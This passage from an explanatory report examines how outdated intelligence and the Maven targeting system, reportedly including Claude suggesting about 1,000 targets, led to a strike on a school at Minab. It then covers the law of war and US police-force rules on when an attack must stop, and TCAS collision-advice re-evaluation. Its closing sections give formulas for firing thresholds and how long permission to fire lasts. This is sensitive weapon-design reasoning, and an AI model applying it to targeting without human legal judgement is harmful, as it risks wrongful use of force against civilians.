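In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked how analysts report concerns about a target, how the military reviews a target after someone raises a concern, and why the school stayed on the list. He also expected the Pentagon to explain why the analyst's concerns "were ignored". The published accounts suggest that the note never reached the people who could have acted on it. That would be a different failure, and disciplining commanders for ignoring a warning would not help the next warning reach them.

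The age of the images does not fully explain the mistake. According to NDTV, the New York Times reported that officials had worked from seven-year-old satellite images in which the school did not appear. Images that old at the time of the strike would date from early 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed the football pitch and the play markings. The officials' images may have been older than reported or less detailed than the commercial one, or the officials may have failed to recognise what they showed.

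The military also had a policy for which records to refresh first. Aydogan, summarising a CNN report, writes that analysts started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed locations until later. This order makes sense for tracking a target's position, since a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change. The persistence filter of Rosen and colleagues would need two expected lifetimes here, a long one for the building and a shorter one for its military use.

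### A thousand targets in a few days

The old classification next entered the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations and choose targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that the school's site was among the targets Maven recommended for that day.

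None of this shows that AI chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express reports that the site was already classified as military when it entered Maven, and that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the operation, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, also said he believed a human made the final decision.

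Talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before the attack, and reviewers had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. One team working around the clock for three days would have had just over four minutes per target. Several teams working in parallel would have had longer, but they would also have needed time to open a recent image, compare it with the record and ask an analyst about the differences.

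Unlike the crew of a ship under attack, the planners were preparing an operation that their own government had chosen to start. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from having to respond to an attack without time to plan. Commanders could therefore at least have asked to change the schedule.

More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of catching an error. If each uses separate evidence, all five will miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But if all five rely on the same entry listing a naval facility, they may all miss it almost every time. Similarly, the two frozen sensors on the Lufthansa A321 outvoted the working one, even though agreement between sources with the same fault is weak evidence. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said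 confidence in the military classification at Minab stayed high throughout the process.

One of two checks that might have brought in separate evidence was target vetting, an optional process that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab.

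The other was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. This review was optional, and none of these specialists examined the site. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators state that before the war the administration had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one and removed such specialists from the teams that develop targets. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of the positions to help with the Iran campaign. A larger team could have checked more sites, but nobody has shown that it would have reached this one among more than a thousand.

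### Conflicting accounts of the failure

Most of what is public about the failure comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts place it at different points.

| Account | Explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, as summarised by NDTV | Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence | More than two dozen unnamed current and former officials |
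| CNN, as summarised by Aydogan | Commanders set aside warnings that the records needed checking | Three unnamed people |
| Washington Post, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) | The building was on the target list as a factory, or someone may have confused it with an arms depot nearby | Two unnamed people, in March |
| Palantir, as quoted by NDTV | The company is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and there is no evidence that its software was to blame | The company's own statement |

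The Washington Post's account, which mentions a factory, is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Later reports agree that the record listed a Revolutionary Guard facility, so the mention of a factory may reflect confusion in the first days. It could also come from a more specific label for part of the same compound.

The Bloomberg and CNN accounts can both be true. CNN's sources described warnings built into the platform on which staff develop targets, and two of them said that commanders moved ahead for "expediency". "It was obviously old info", one person told the network. Other staff, further along the process, may have seen only Maven's output. If they expected Maven to detect outdated records, they would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that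 users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract terms.

Palantir's denial is consistent with both accounts, because software can work as specified while its users depend on a check it does not perform. The denial also leaves open whether the company knew what users expected and, if so, whether it corrected them.

The warnings that CNN describes may also have been too common to be much use. If much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, as the network reported, many records probably needed a warning. A commander could not have picked out the school from a long list of records with the same warning. But so many warnings would have been a reason to delay striking the fixed targets until someone had checked them.

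These accounts call for different remedies. If staff relied on a check that did not exist, Palantir or the military can build it. If commanders saw warnings and overrode them, another warning will do little unless it also stops the target from going forward. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, places the duty to verify the accuracy of intelligence on the command, and told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to do so.

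### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had not ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Investigators in a separate inquiry had interviewed the service members involved, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see the details.

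If that is right, a second correction was not reaching the people who needed it. Cohen's sources said that commanders who were still launching strikes could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes. A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the findings, which Central Command received in April, needed further examination because the failures went back years.

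The Pentagon then kept the report from the public. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, says that unnamed sources told Bloomberg in mid-October that top Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The sources said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force the report's release. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site citing The Atlantic, reported that the government had still not named the causes of the strike. Until the report appears, outsiders cannot check the anonymous accounts against the databases' logs, which should record who saw which warning and when.

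### What Central Command changed

Central Command has changed its procedures without waiting for publication. In late May, Cooper sent his forces a memo reminding them to distinguish civilians from fighters in "every target nomination". A spokesman described it as a general reminder, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Such a reminder may make people more careful, but they can still approve the wrong target if they rely on an outdated entry.

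The later changes address the information itself. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Central Command included open data sources on where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven, and that AI will now check further data to establish what a building is used for. It also reports that Palantir has enabled Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag anything that would disqualify a target.

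These changes nearly give Maven the function some staff had wrongly thought it had. The open data is probably the most useful part, because it does not depend on the old database. The school at Minab had been visible online for years, according to Just Security, so even a simple search might have led someone to question the target. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

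Public data can also be wrong, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should prompt a closer look before anyone removes or approves the target. Some defence officials and experts warn privately that the chance of another Minab is still high. A school that opened last month may not appear in any public source, in which case the new checks would not flag a record that still lists its building as a barracks.

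## What the law requires when a threat ends

The people who approved the strike on the school at Minab relied on a record that no longer matched the site. Whether they broke the law depends on rules that require attackers to check a target beforehand and to stop once they learn that it is the wrong one. In war, a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or retreating, because these rules don't depend on whether the target is dangerous at that moment. Soldiers may no longer attack an enemy who has surrendered or is incapacitated, or a building that has stopped serving a military purpose. For police in the United States, the lawful use of deadly force does depend on the threat. An engineer therefore has to know which law applies before deciding what should make a weapon stop.

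### When an attack must stop

The main rules for war are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as hospitals do. They must also do so if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

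This duty can arise because the target's status has changed. If soldiers have been using a farmhouse and then leave, it normally becomes a civilian building again. The treaty defines a military objective partly by the advantage that destroying it offers "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building that was a military objective last week may not be one today. Even if the target remains military, a change can alter the balance between civilian harm and military advantage. Suppose a missile launcher stands beside a block of flats. Destroying it before it fires at a city may justify some risk to the residents. Once it has fired its last missile and cannot be reloaded for days, destroying it gains much less, and the same risk may be excessive.

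Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The guard robot described earlier checks only whether a man is holding a weapon. That would be the wrong test on a battlefield, because the robot would keep firing at an unconscious soldier whose hand was still closed around his rifle.

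Both articles allow for some delay in noticing a change. Article 57(2)(b) applies once the mistake "becomes apparent", and Article 41 covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. A soldier does not break the rule by firing a fraction of a second after a surrender that nobody could yet have noticed. The "should" standard is harder for machines to meet. If a soldier in the weapon's place would have seen a white flag, a state would struggle to defend the attack by arguing that its weapon had no software to recognise one.

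### Who has to obey

Additional Protocol I binds the more than 170 states that have joined it. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel and Turkey are not parties. All four must still follow customary international law, which comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, found that custom includes the duties to verify a target, to cancel a mistaken attack and to spare people who are out of the fight. Sari also treats the duty to verify as custom.

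In the ICRC's study, the customary duty to cancel is slightly weaker than the treaty's. The customary rule requires a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, while the treaty requires the party to cancel or suspend it. The US government has criticised the study's methods, though it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

Some states are careful not to accept new obligations. In September 2026, Turkey accepted a UN text on autonomous weapons that uses "must" in several paragraphs. According to an automatically generated UN transcript, its delegate said that those paragraphs bind each state only as far as its existing obligations go, and that accepting them did not mean recognising them as settled customary law.

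### Targets chosen after launch

An operator who launches a missile at a particular tank can verify the target before launch. An autonomous weapon may instead receive only a description of the kind of target to attack. When the operator switches the weapon on, nobody knows which tank it will find, if any.

Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and singling out the particular person or object. The last part cannot happen until the weapon has found something, so he concludes that nobody can complete the duty when the weapon is activated. This also affects the rule against excessive civilian harm, because an attacker cannot weigh the harm of an attack against its advantage without knowing that the target is military. Sari cites a 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute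 that left open how long an assessment stays valid after activation and whether someone has to keep it current.

Several governments hold that people can do what the law requires before the weapon starts. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons debated this at its last session, in August and September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the arguments. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, without supervising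 it continuously.

This view rests on a legal standard based on what commanders expect. Singapore's delegate called the standard prospective and "not of perfect prediction", and the UK pointed out that Article 57 refers to expected effects and anticipated advantage. For example, if a commander sends a weapon to look for tanks in an empty desert for 30 minutes, the commander's assessment will very probably hold for that long.

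The same reasoning fails when the assessment quickly becomes outdated or the weapon searches for a long time. Suppose the soldiers in the farmhouse have a 10 percent chance of leaving each hour. The chance that they are still there is 90 percent after one hour but 53 percent after six. Singapore's example is a good argument about threats that arrive in seconds, but it has little bearing on a weapon that circles for hours. Article 57(2)(b) also favours a continuing duty because it refers to suspending an attack, which is possible only after the attack has begun.

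Those who deny a continuing duty can answer that a mistake has to become apparent to someone, and an operator with no radio link to the weapon learns nothing after launch. But if that were the whole rule, a state could avoid the duty to cancel by building weapons that send back no information. Other rules partly prevent this. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, and the Protocol prohibits weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A commander who has weapons both with and without a working link may therefore have to use one with a link against a target that could change.

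The law is harder to apply when the weapon's software detects the change but no person does. The hypothetical guard robot's camera detected that the man had dropped his weapon, but the program didn't use that reading when it decided to fire. Lawyers could argue that nothing became apparent, since the duty applies to people and no person knew. They could also argue that the state had the information and chose a design that ignored it. The second argument seems better, because under the first a state could avoid the duty by keeping sensor readings out of the decision to fire.

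The ICRC's position combines elements of both views. Its delegate told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. According to Sari, the ICRC also suggests that operators must complete verification before launch and holds that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine. If Sari is right that verification cannot be completed at launch, and the ICRC is right that only people may make legal assessments, then using a weapon that finds its own targets would be unlawful unless a person checked each target. Supporters of using such weapons without that check therefore have to reject one of these claims or show that matching a target to a description isn't a legal assessment.

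### A weapon that cannot be recalled

Artillery shells can't be recalled once fired, but no one considers them unlawful for that reason. When the UK joined Additional Protocol I, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On this reading, a gunner who sees children run into the target area while a shell is in the air has not broken Article 57(2)(b), but he breaks it if he then fires another shell.

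This reasoning is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because it may fly for hours, while a shell flies for perhaps a minute. The longer a weapon stays beyond recall, the more the commander has to be able to predict at launch. Jamming can also disable a weapon's recall function during the flight. A commander who expects jamming should therefore plan the attack as if recall were impossible.

One response is to make the weapon end its own mission. The UN group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for autonomous weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a state could meet this requirement with a timer alone. A timer limits how long an outdated assessment can do harm, but it doesn't detect that the assessment is outdated, so a weapon that destroys itself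 after 30 minutes can still hit a crew that surrendered in the twelfth minute.

Restricting the targets gives more protection in this case. In the debate, the ICRC's delegate asked states to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to exclude objects that are military only because of their location, purpose or use. A tank usually remains a military objective for the whole flight, but the farmhouse may stop being one. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly. That would avoid most of the difficulty of recognising surrender, though a tank's crew could still climb out to surrender.

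### The US directive

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (January 2023), requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

This rule deals directly with old information, but it applies only when the weapon exceeds a limit that people set in advance. If a convoy is due to cross a bridge within an hour and does not appear, the weapon has to stop or request operator input. If the convoy appears on time but is now carrying refugees, the weapon has not exceeded any limit of time or place, and the clause helps only if the operator has also set a limit that covers passengers. The directive is also a policy that the department can change, and it does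 not replace the duty to cancel.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank could be anywhere within about 300 square kilometres after 20 minutes, and that area might also contain another unit's tanks or other kinds of vehicles.

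The answer may change the weapon's legal category. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects targets itself. In the United Nations transcript that records Turkey's statement, the chair of the UN group made a similar distinction between a specific group that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation, and a class of objects from which the system chooses. A swarm that searches for scattered tanks may therefore start its mission as a semi-autonomous weapon and end it as an autonomous one, without any change to its software.

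In 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to define how tightly a target group must be bounded. A time limit on the group would help more with tanks that have scattered. The Pentagon could, for instance, require an operator to decide again once the formation that justified the attack no longer exists.

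### What the UN talks produced

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, but the December 2025 draft included specific limits on the types of targets, the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own. It was also meant to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention, for example through learning during use, so a weapon could not extend its own search by an hour.

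The proposals set no figure for any of these limits, as the ICRC's delegate noted of area and time during the final session. The delegate also said that militaries already applied the proposed measures to existing weapons. By then the chair's proposals no longer limited the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for that limit to be restored. The limit is relevant to outdated estimates because a weapon allowed only one attack cannot go on to attack a second target based on an assessment made for the first.

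Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures would be duties. Canada said they should depend on context and were neither existing nor cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had argued in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. It wanted the group to spell out existing rules and specific measures that help implement them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* adds that under a set of principles from 2019, which the US helped draft and has cited ever since, people cannot hand their responsibility for compliance to machines.

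The group adopted its report by consensus in early September, according to its chair. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, complains in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that it no longer refers to predictability, reliability or traceability. The chair says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting, that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, which the Lieber Institute published, concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing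 law.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations immediately, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, but any one country could block the proposal under the consensus rule.

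The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Their disagreement makes little difference for a weapon in use before 2028. Its users must apply Articles 41 and 57 or the corresponding customary law, and no international text sets the number of minutes after which an assessment is too old.

### The duty to verify at Minab

People approved the Minab site as a target before launch, and no weapon selected a target afterward. The main legal question is therefore whether those people did everything feasible to verify that the site was a military objective. This duty binds the United States under customary international law.

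Sari's four parts show where the verification may have failed. The planners had gathered much information but, by most accounts, had no recent, independent view of the site. They may not have judged how reliable the record was, though its age was a reason to doubt it. They based the target's legal category on that record, so the category was wrong if the record was. They also failed to single out the target, because one entry covered both the base and the school. The Protocol presumes that a school is civilian in case of doubt, but planners can apply this presumption only if they know the building may be a school.

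"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Critics of the planners can argue that the attacker set the schedule and could have left doubtful fixed sites off the first day's list. This seems stronger than the defenders' argument that there were many targets and only a few days to review them. A building that has stood in one place for a decade will usually still be there a week later, so checking it again would be infeasible only if the delay caused an unusually large military disadvantage.

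Central Command said that humans kept the final authority, but they may not have verified the target, since a person can also approve a strike based on an outdated record. The United States has long maintained that commanders should be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Under that standard, the judgment of the Minab strike depends largely on whether a 2019 note in an unconnected system was "reasonably available". The same military had written the note, but the officer who approved the strike may have had no way to find it.

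This is also why a breach by the state and a crime by a person must be judged separately. A state can fail in its duty to verify because its databases do not share corrections, even if each officer acted in good faith. A war crime, which the UN mission thought possible here, requires a guilty state of mind. Deliberately attacking a building known to be a school would meet that test, while honestly mistaking it for a barracks normally would not. Recklessness lies between the two, and in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* that it can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The conflicting accounts of Minab therefore matter legally, because commanders who overrode warnings that the records were old would be far more exposed to criminal liability than staff who believed that Maven would have flagged a problem.

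In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires people to learn from the strike and make reforms to prevent another failure. Whatever a court might decide about the first day's strike, a military that has learned its old records can be wrong can no longer assume the next one is reliable.

### Police force in US law

The end of a threat directly affects whether US police may lawfully use force. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable seizures, and courts ask whether a reasonable officer at the scene would have considered the force necessary.

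In *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), officers fired 15 shots within about ten seconds at a driver who was trying to escape after a dangerous chase. The Supreme Court found no violation. It held that officers who may shoot to end a severe threat to the public "need not stop shooting until the threat has ended". It added that the case would have been different if the officers had begun a second round of shots after the first had clearly incapacitated the driver, or if he had clearly given himself up. A pause in firing counts against officers because it gives them time to reassess the threat.

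In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a court judging an officer's use of force must consider all the circumstances, including what happened before the moment of threat. An officer had stopped a driver over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, the officer jumped onto its doorsill and, about two seconds later, fatally shot the driver. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because earlier events can make the same movement look more or less threatening. It did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him.

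Under *Barnes*, earlier events are evidence of how a reasonable officer would have understood the situation when he fired, but an earlier threat cannot substitute for a present one. If officers stop a car because it is on a list of stolen vehicles, a court could consider what they knew about the list's age.

The two bodies of law give different answers in some ordinary situations:

| What the person does | Enemy soldier in war | Suspect facing US police |
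|---|---|---|
| Clearly surrenders | Attack must stop | Shooting must stop |
| Lies unconscious from a wound | Attack must stop | Shooting must stop |
| Drops his weapon and runs | Attack may continue | Shooting must stop, unless he still seriously endangers others |
| Sleeps beside his weapon | Attack may begin | No ground to shoot |

A machine that moves from one setting to the other needs different conditions for stopping, even if its sensors and gun stay the same. The guard robot that shot a man 15 seconds after he dropped his weapon would clearly fail the police standard, because no reasonable officer watching him would still have seen a threat. The corrected robot, which fires for half a second too long because its images arrive late, would fare better under *Plumhoff*. But courts developed their tolerance for such delays to account for the limits of human perception under stress, and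 neither case establishes how much delay they should accept from a manufacturer that could have paid for a faster computer.

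## How to make a system re-evaluate, and how to test that it does

A duty to stop once a mistake becomes apparent does little good if the system never checks for mistakes. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close, checks about once a second. TCAS only advises pilots and uses no force, but its designers, like weapon designers, had to work out how to change or withdraw a response when the estimate behind it changes. Two accidents showed that they had not fully solved this problem.

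### Recalculating the advice every second

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time until the aircraft are closest. When that time gets short and the altitudes are similar, the computer predicts the vertical gap if its own aircraft climbs and if it descends, and normally advises whichever leaves the larger gap. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one advises a climb and the other a descent.

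The computer then repeats its assessment every second. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, it can strengthen, weaken, reverse or end its advice. It can strengthen the advice immediately, for example by asking for a steeper climb, but it waits at least five seconds before ending it and ten before weakening it. The advice may therefore slightly outlast the danger, but this does little harm because the aircraft only climbs somewhat further than necessary. A gun would need the opposite arrangement, in which it can stop firing immediately but must wait before escalating.

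TCAS announces "Clear of conflict" in the cockpit when the danger has passed. If it has merely lost track of the other aircraft, it removes its advice without that announcement, and the pilots should keep looking out because a collision may still be possible. Many trackers don't distinguish between a threat that has ended and one they can no longer track.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites safety studies in which TCAS cut near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, although it also caused a few.

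### Two accidents in which the advice did not reverse

On 31 January 2001, near Yaizu in Japan, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 747 to descend just as their TCAS issued an instruction to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of an approaching DC-10 followed their TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft were descending. Once the crews saw each other, they avoided a collision with violent manoeuvres, which injured 100 people on the 747.

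On 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev 154 to descend, not knowing that TCAS had issued any advice. The crew descended, although their TCAS advised them to climb. A Boeing 757 also descended, as its TCAS advised, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

The danger in both cases was real and had not ended. The advice to descend was right until the other crew descended too, and then it became stale. Reversing it might have sent one aircraft up while the other went down.

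The software failed to reverse its advice for different reasons in the two cases. The aircraft near Yaizu had version 6.04a, which could reverse its advice only when the other aircraft had no TCAS, as Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar explain in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. The slides in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) list a flaw in version 7.0 as a contributory factor in both accidents, but according to the later guide, only the Überlingen aircraft had that version.

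Version 7.0 could reverse its advice between two equipped aircraft, but two of its rules could prevent it from doing so. The first kept the advice in place for as long as it would have worked if the aircraft's own crew had followed it, even if they were doing the opposite and the computer could measure that. The second required a minimum vertical gap before a reversal, so the software did not reverse the advice when two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other as they descended together.

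### What the correction achieved

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped test TCAS, dates the proposed correction to 2004. With the change, the computer monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the crew is not following the advice, the computer uses the measured speed instead of the speed expected if they complied. The change also relaxed the rule about the minimum gap. Version 7.1 includes the change and makes this kind of reversal only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advice and at least four seconds remain before the closest approach, because crews need time to respond to each instruction.

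Several teams each simulated the change in a million or more encounters. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The table shows near-collisions when both aircraft had TCAS, as a percentage of the number when neither had it.

| Simulated airspace | Both crews follow the advice | One crew ignores it, version 7.0 | One crew ignores it, with the change |
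|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| International standard model | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

In a separate set of encounters that reproduced the fault, the change reduced near-collisions by 46 percent. At the lowest altitudes the reduction was only 24 percent, because the first advice there comes 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach. Under the timing rules of version 7.1, that leaves one to six seconds in which the system can reverse its advice.

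If every crew followed the advice, re-evaluation would cause slightly more near-collisions than it prevented. It becomes worthwhile once crews disregard more than about 1 percent of the advice, and they disregard far more than that. In recordings from the airspace around Boston, most pilots did not respond both promptly and correctly.

Zeitlin and colleagues estimated that without the change, the fault would cause one mid-air collision in Europe every four years. They extrapolated from two incidents at one airline, and their error range for the incident rate implies anywhere from about one collision a year to one every 30 years.

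The correction was slow to reach aircraft. The standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, but Europe did not require that version on all larger aeroplanes until December 2015, more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision. The current EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, accepts either version 7.1 or the newer ACAS Xa. US rules still permit version 7.0, and version 6.04a in some airspace.

### ACAS X: a cost for every action

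TCAS projects a path for each aircraft and compares it with fixed limits. Its successor, ACAS X, which Katz (2025) also highlights as a collision avoidance system approved by regulators, takes more account of uncertainty. Every second, the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, calculates a probability distribution over the possible positions and speeds of both aircraft, because all measurements contain some error. It uses the distribution to look up a penalty for each possible action in a table that designers computed in advance from a model of how aircraft move, then picks the action with the lowest penalty. The actions include advising a climb or a descent, announcing that the conflict is over, and doing nothing.

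In a simplified example, an avoidance manoeuvre always works and carries a penalty of 5 units, while a collision carries a penalty of 1,000. Doing nothing then has a lower expected penalty than the manoeuvre only while the chance of a collision is below 0.5 percent.

The advice already on display is one of the inputs to the table, so designers can penalise a reversal without forbidding it for a fixed time, and ACAS Xa has no minimum durations. Like hysteresis, the penalty keeps the advice steady when the evidence wavers, but strong new evidence can outweigh it at once, whereas a timer would have to run out first. The weakness is that the results depend on the model and the penalties. If the model underestimates how often crews ignore advice, the table will tend to keep bad advice too long.

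Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025, though EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

### How long permission to act should last

TCAS usually gets fresh data every second. A system that has to act during longer gaps between updates needs a rule for how long its last estimate still justifies the action.

Suppose that threats of a certain kind last 30 seconds on average, and that a threat is equally likely to end in any given second, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it is still there after t seconds is e^(−t/30). If the system is 99 percent certain at the start and receives no new evidence, the probability of a threat falls to 0.99 × e^(−t/30). If the system may act only above 90 percent, its permission expires when

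0.99 × e^(−t/30) = 0.9, so t = 30 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 2.9 seconds

In general, the expiry time is the average duration multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the starting probability to the required probability. It is much shorter than the average duration because the system has to stop while most threats are still present. After 2.9 seconds, only one threat in eleven has ended.

The time limit on a permission to act has to start when the sensor captures the data. If an image takes 0.3 seconds to process, a 2.9-second permission has 2.6 seconds left when the result arrives. A real detection renews the permission, but a tracker's prediction made without new detections must not. If the sensor has a clear view of the place and detects nothing, the estimated probability that the threat exists should fall faster than it would from the passage of time alone.

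### Where the 90 percent comes from

The required probability depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of using force against something harmless and M the cost of failing to act against a real threat. At a probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold is 90 percent if wrongful force is nine times as bad as a missed threat. The harm from a mistake varies between actions by the same system, so their expiry times vary too. The ratios below are invented, and the threats again last 30 seconds on average.

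| Action | Cost of acting needlessly, compared with failing to act | Required probability | Permission expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 9 times as high | 90% | 2.9 seconds |
| Sound a warning | Equal | 50% | 20 seconds |
| Keep the camera pointed at the object | One nineteenth | 5% | 90 seconds |

The formula assumes that force always stops a real threat. If force works only half the time, holding back loses half as much, so the threshold for firing rises to about 95 percent and the permission lasts 1.3 seconds.

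No engineer can measure the ratio of F to M, because it is a judgement about how many wrongful shootings are as bad as one missed attack. Someone with the authority to make that judgement has to make it openly, since any threshold in the software implies a ratio, even a threshold that a programmer picked for convenience. The law also forbids some shootings whatever the ratio, such as a soldier shooting a prisoner.

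### Threats that do not end at a constant rate

Assuming a constant chance of ending simplifies the mathematics, but few real threats behave that way. A missile with 30 seconds of flight left may be almost certain to remain dangerous for 29 seconds and certain to be harmless after that. The formula would end the permission after 2.9 seconds, long before the danger had passed.

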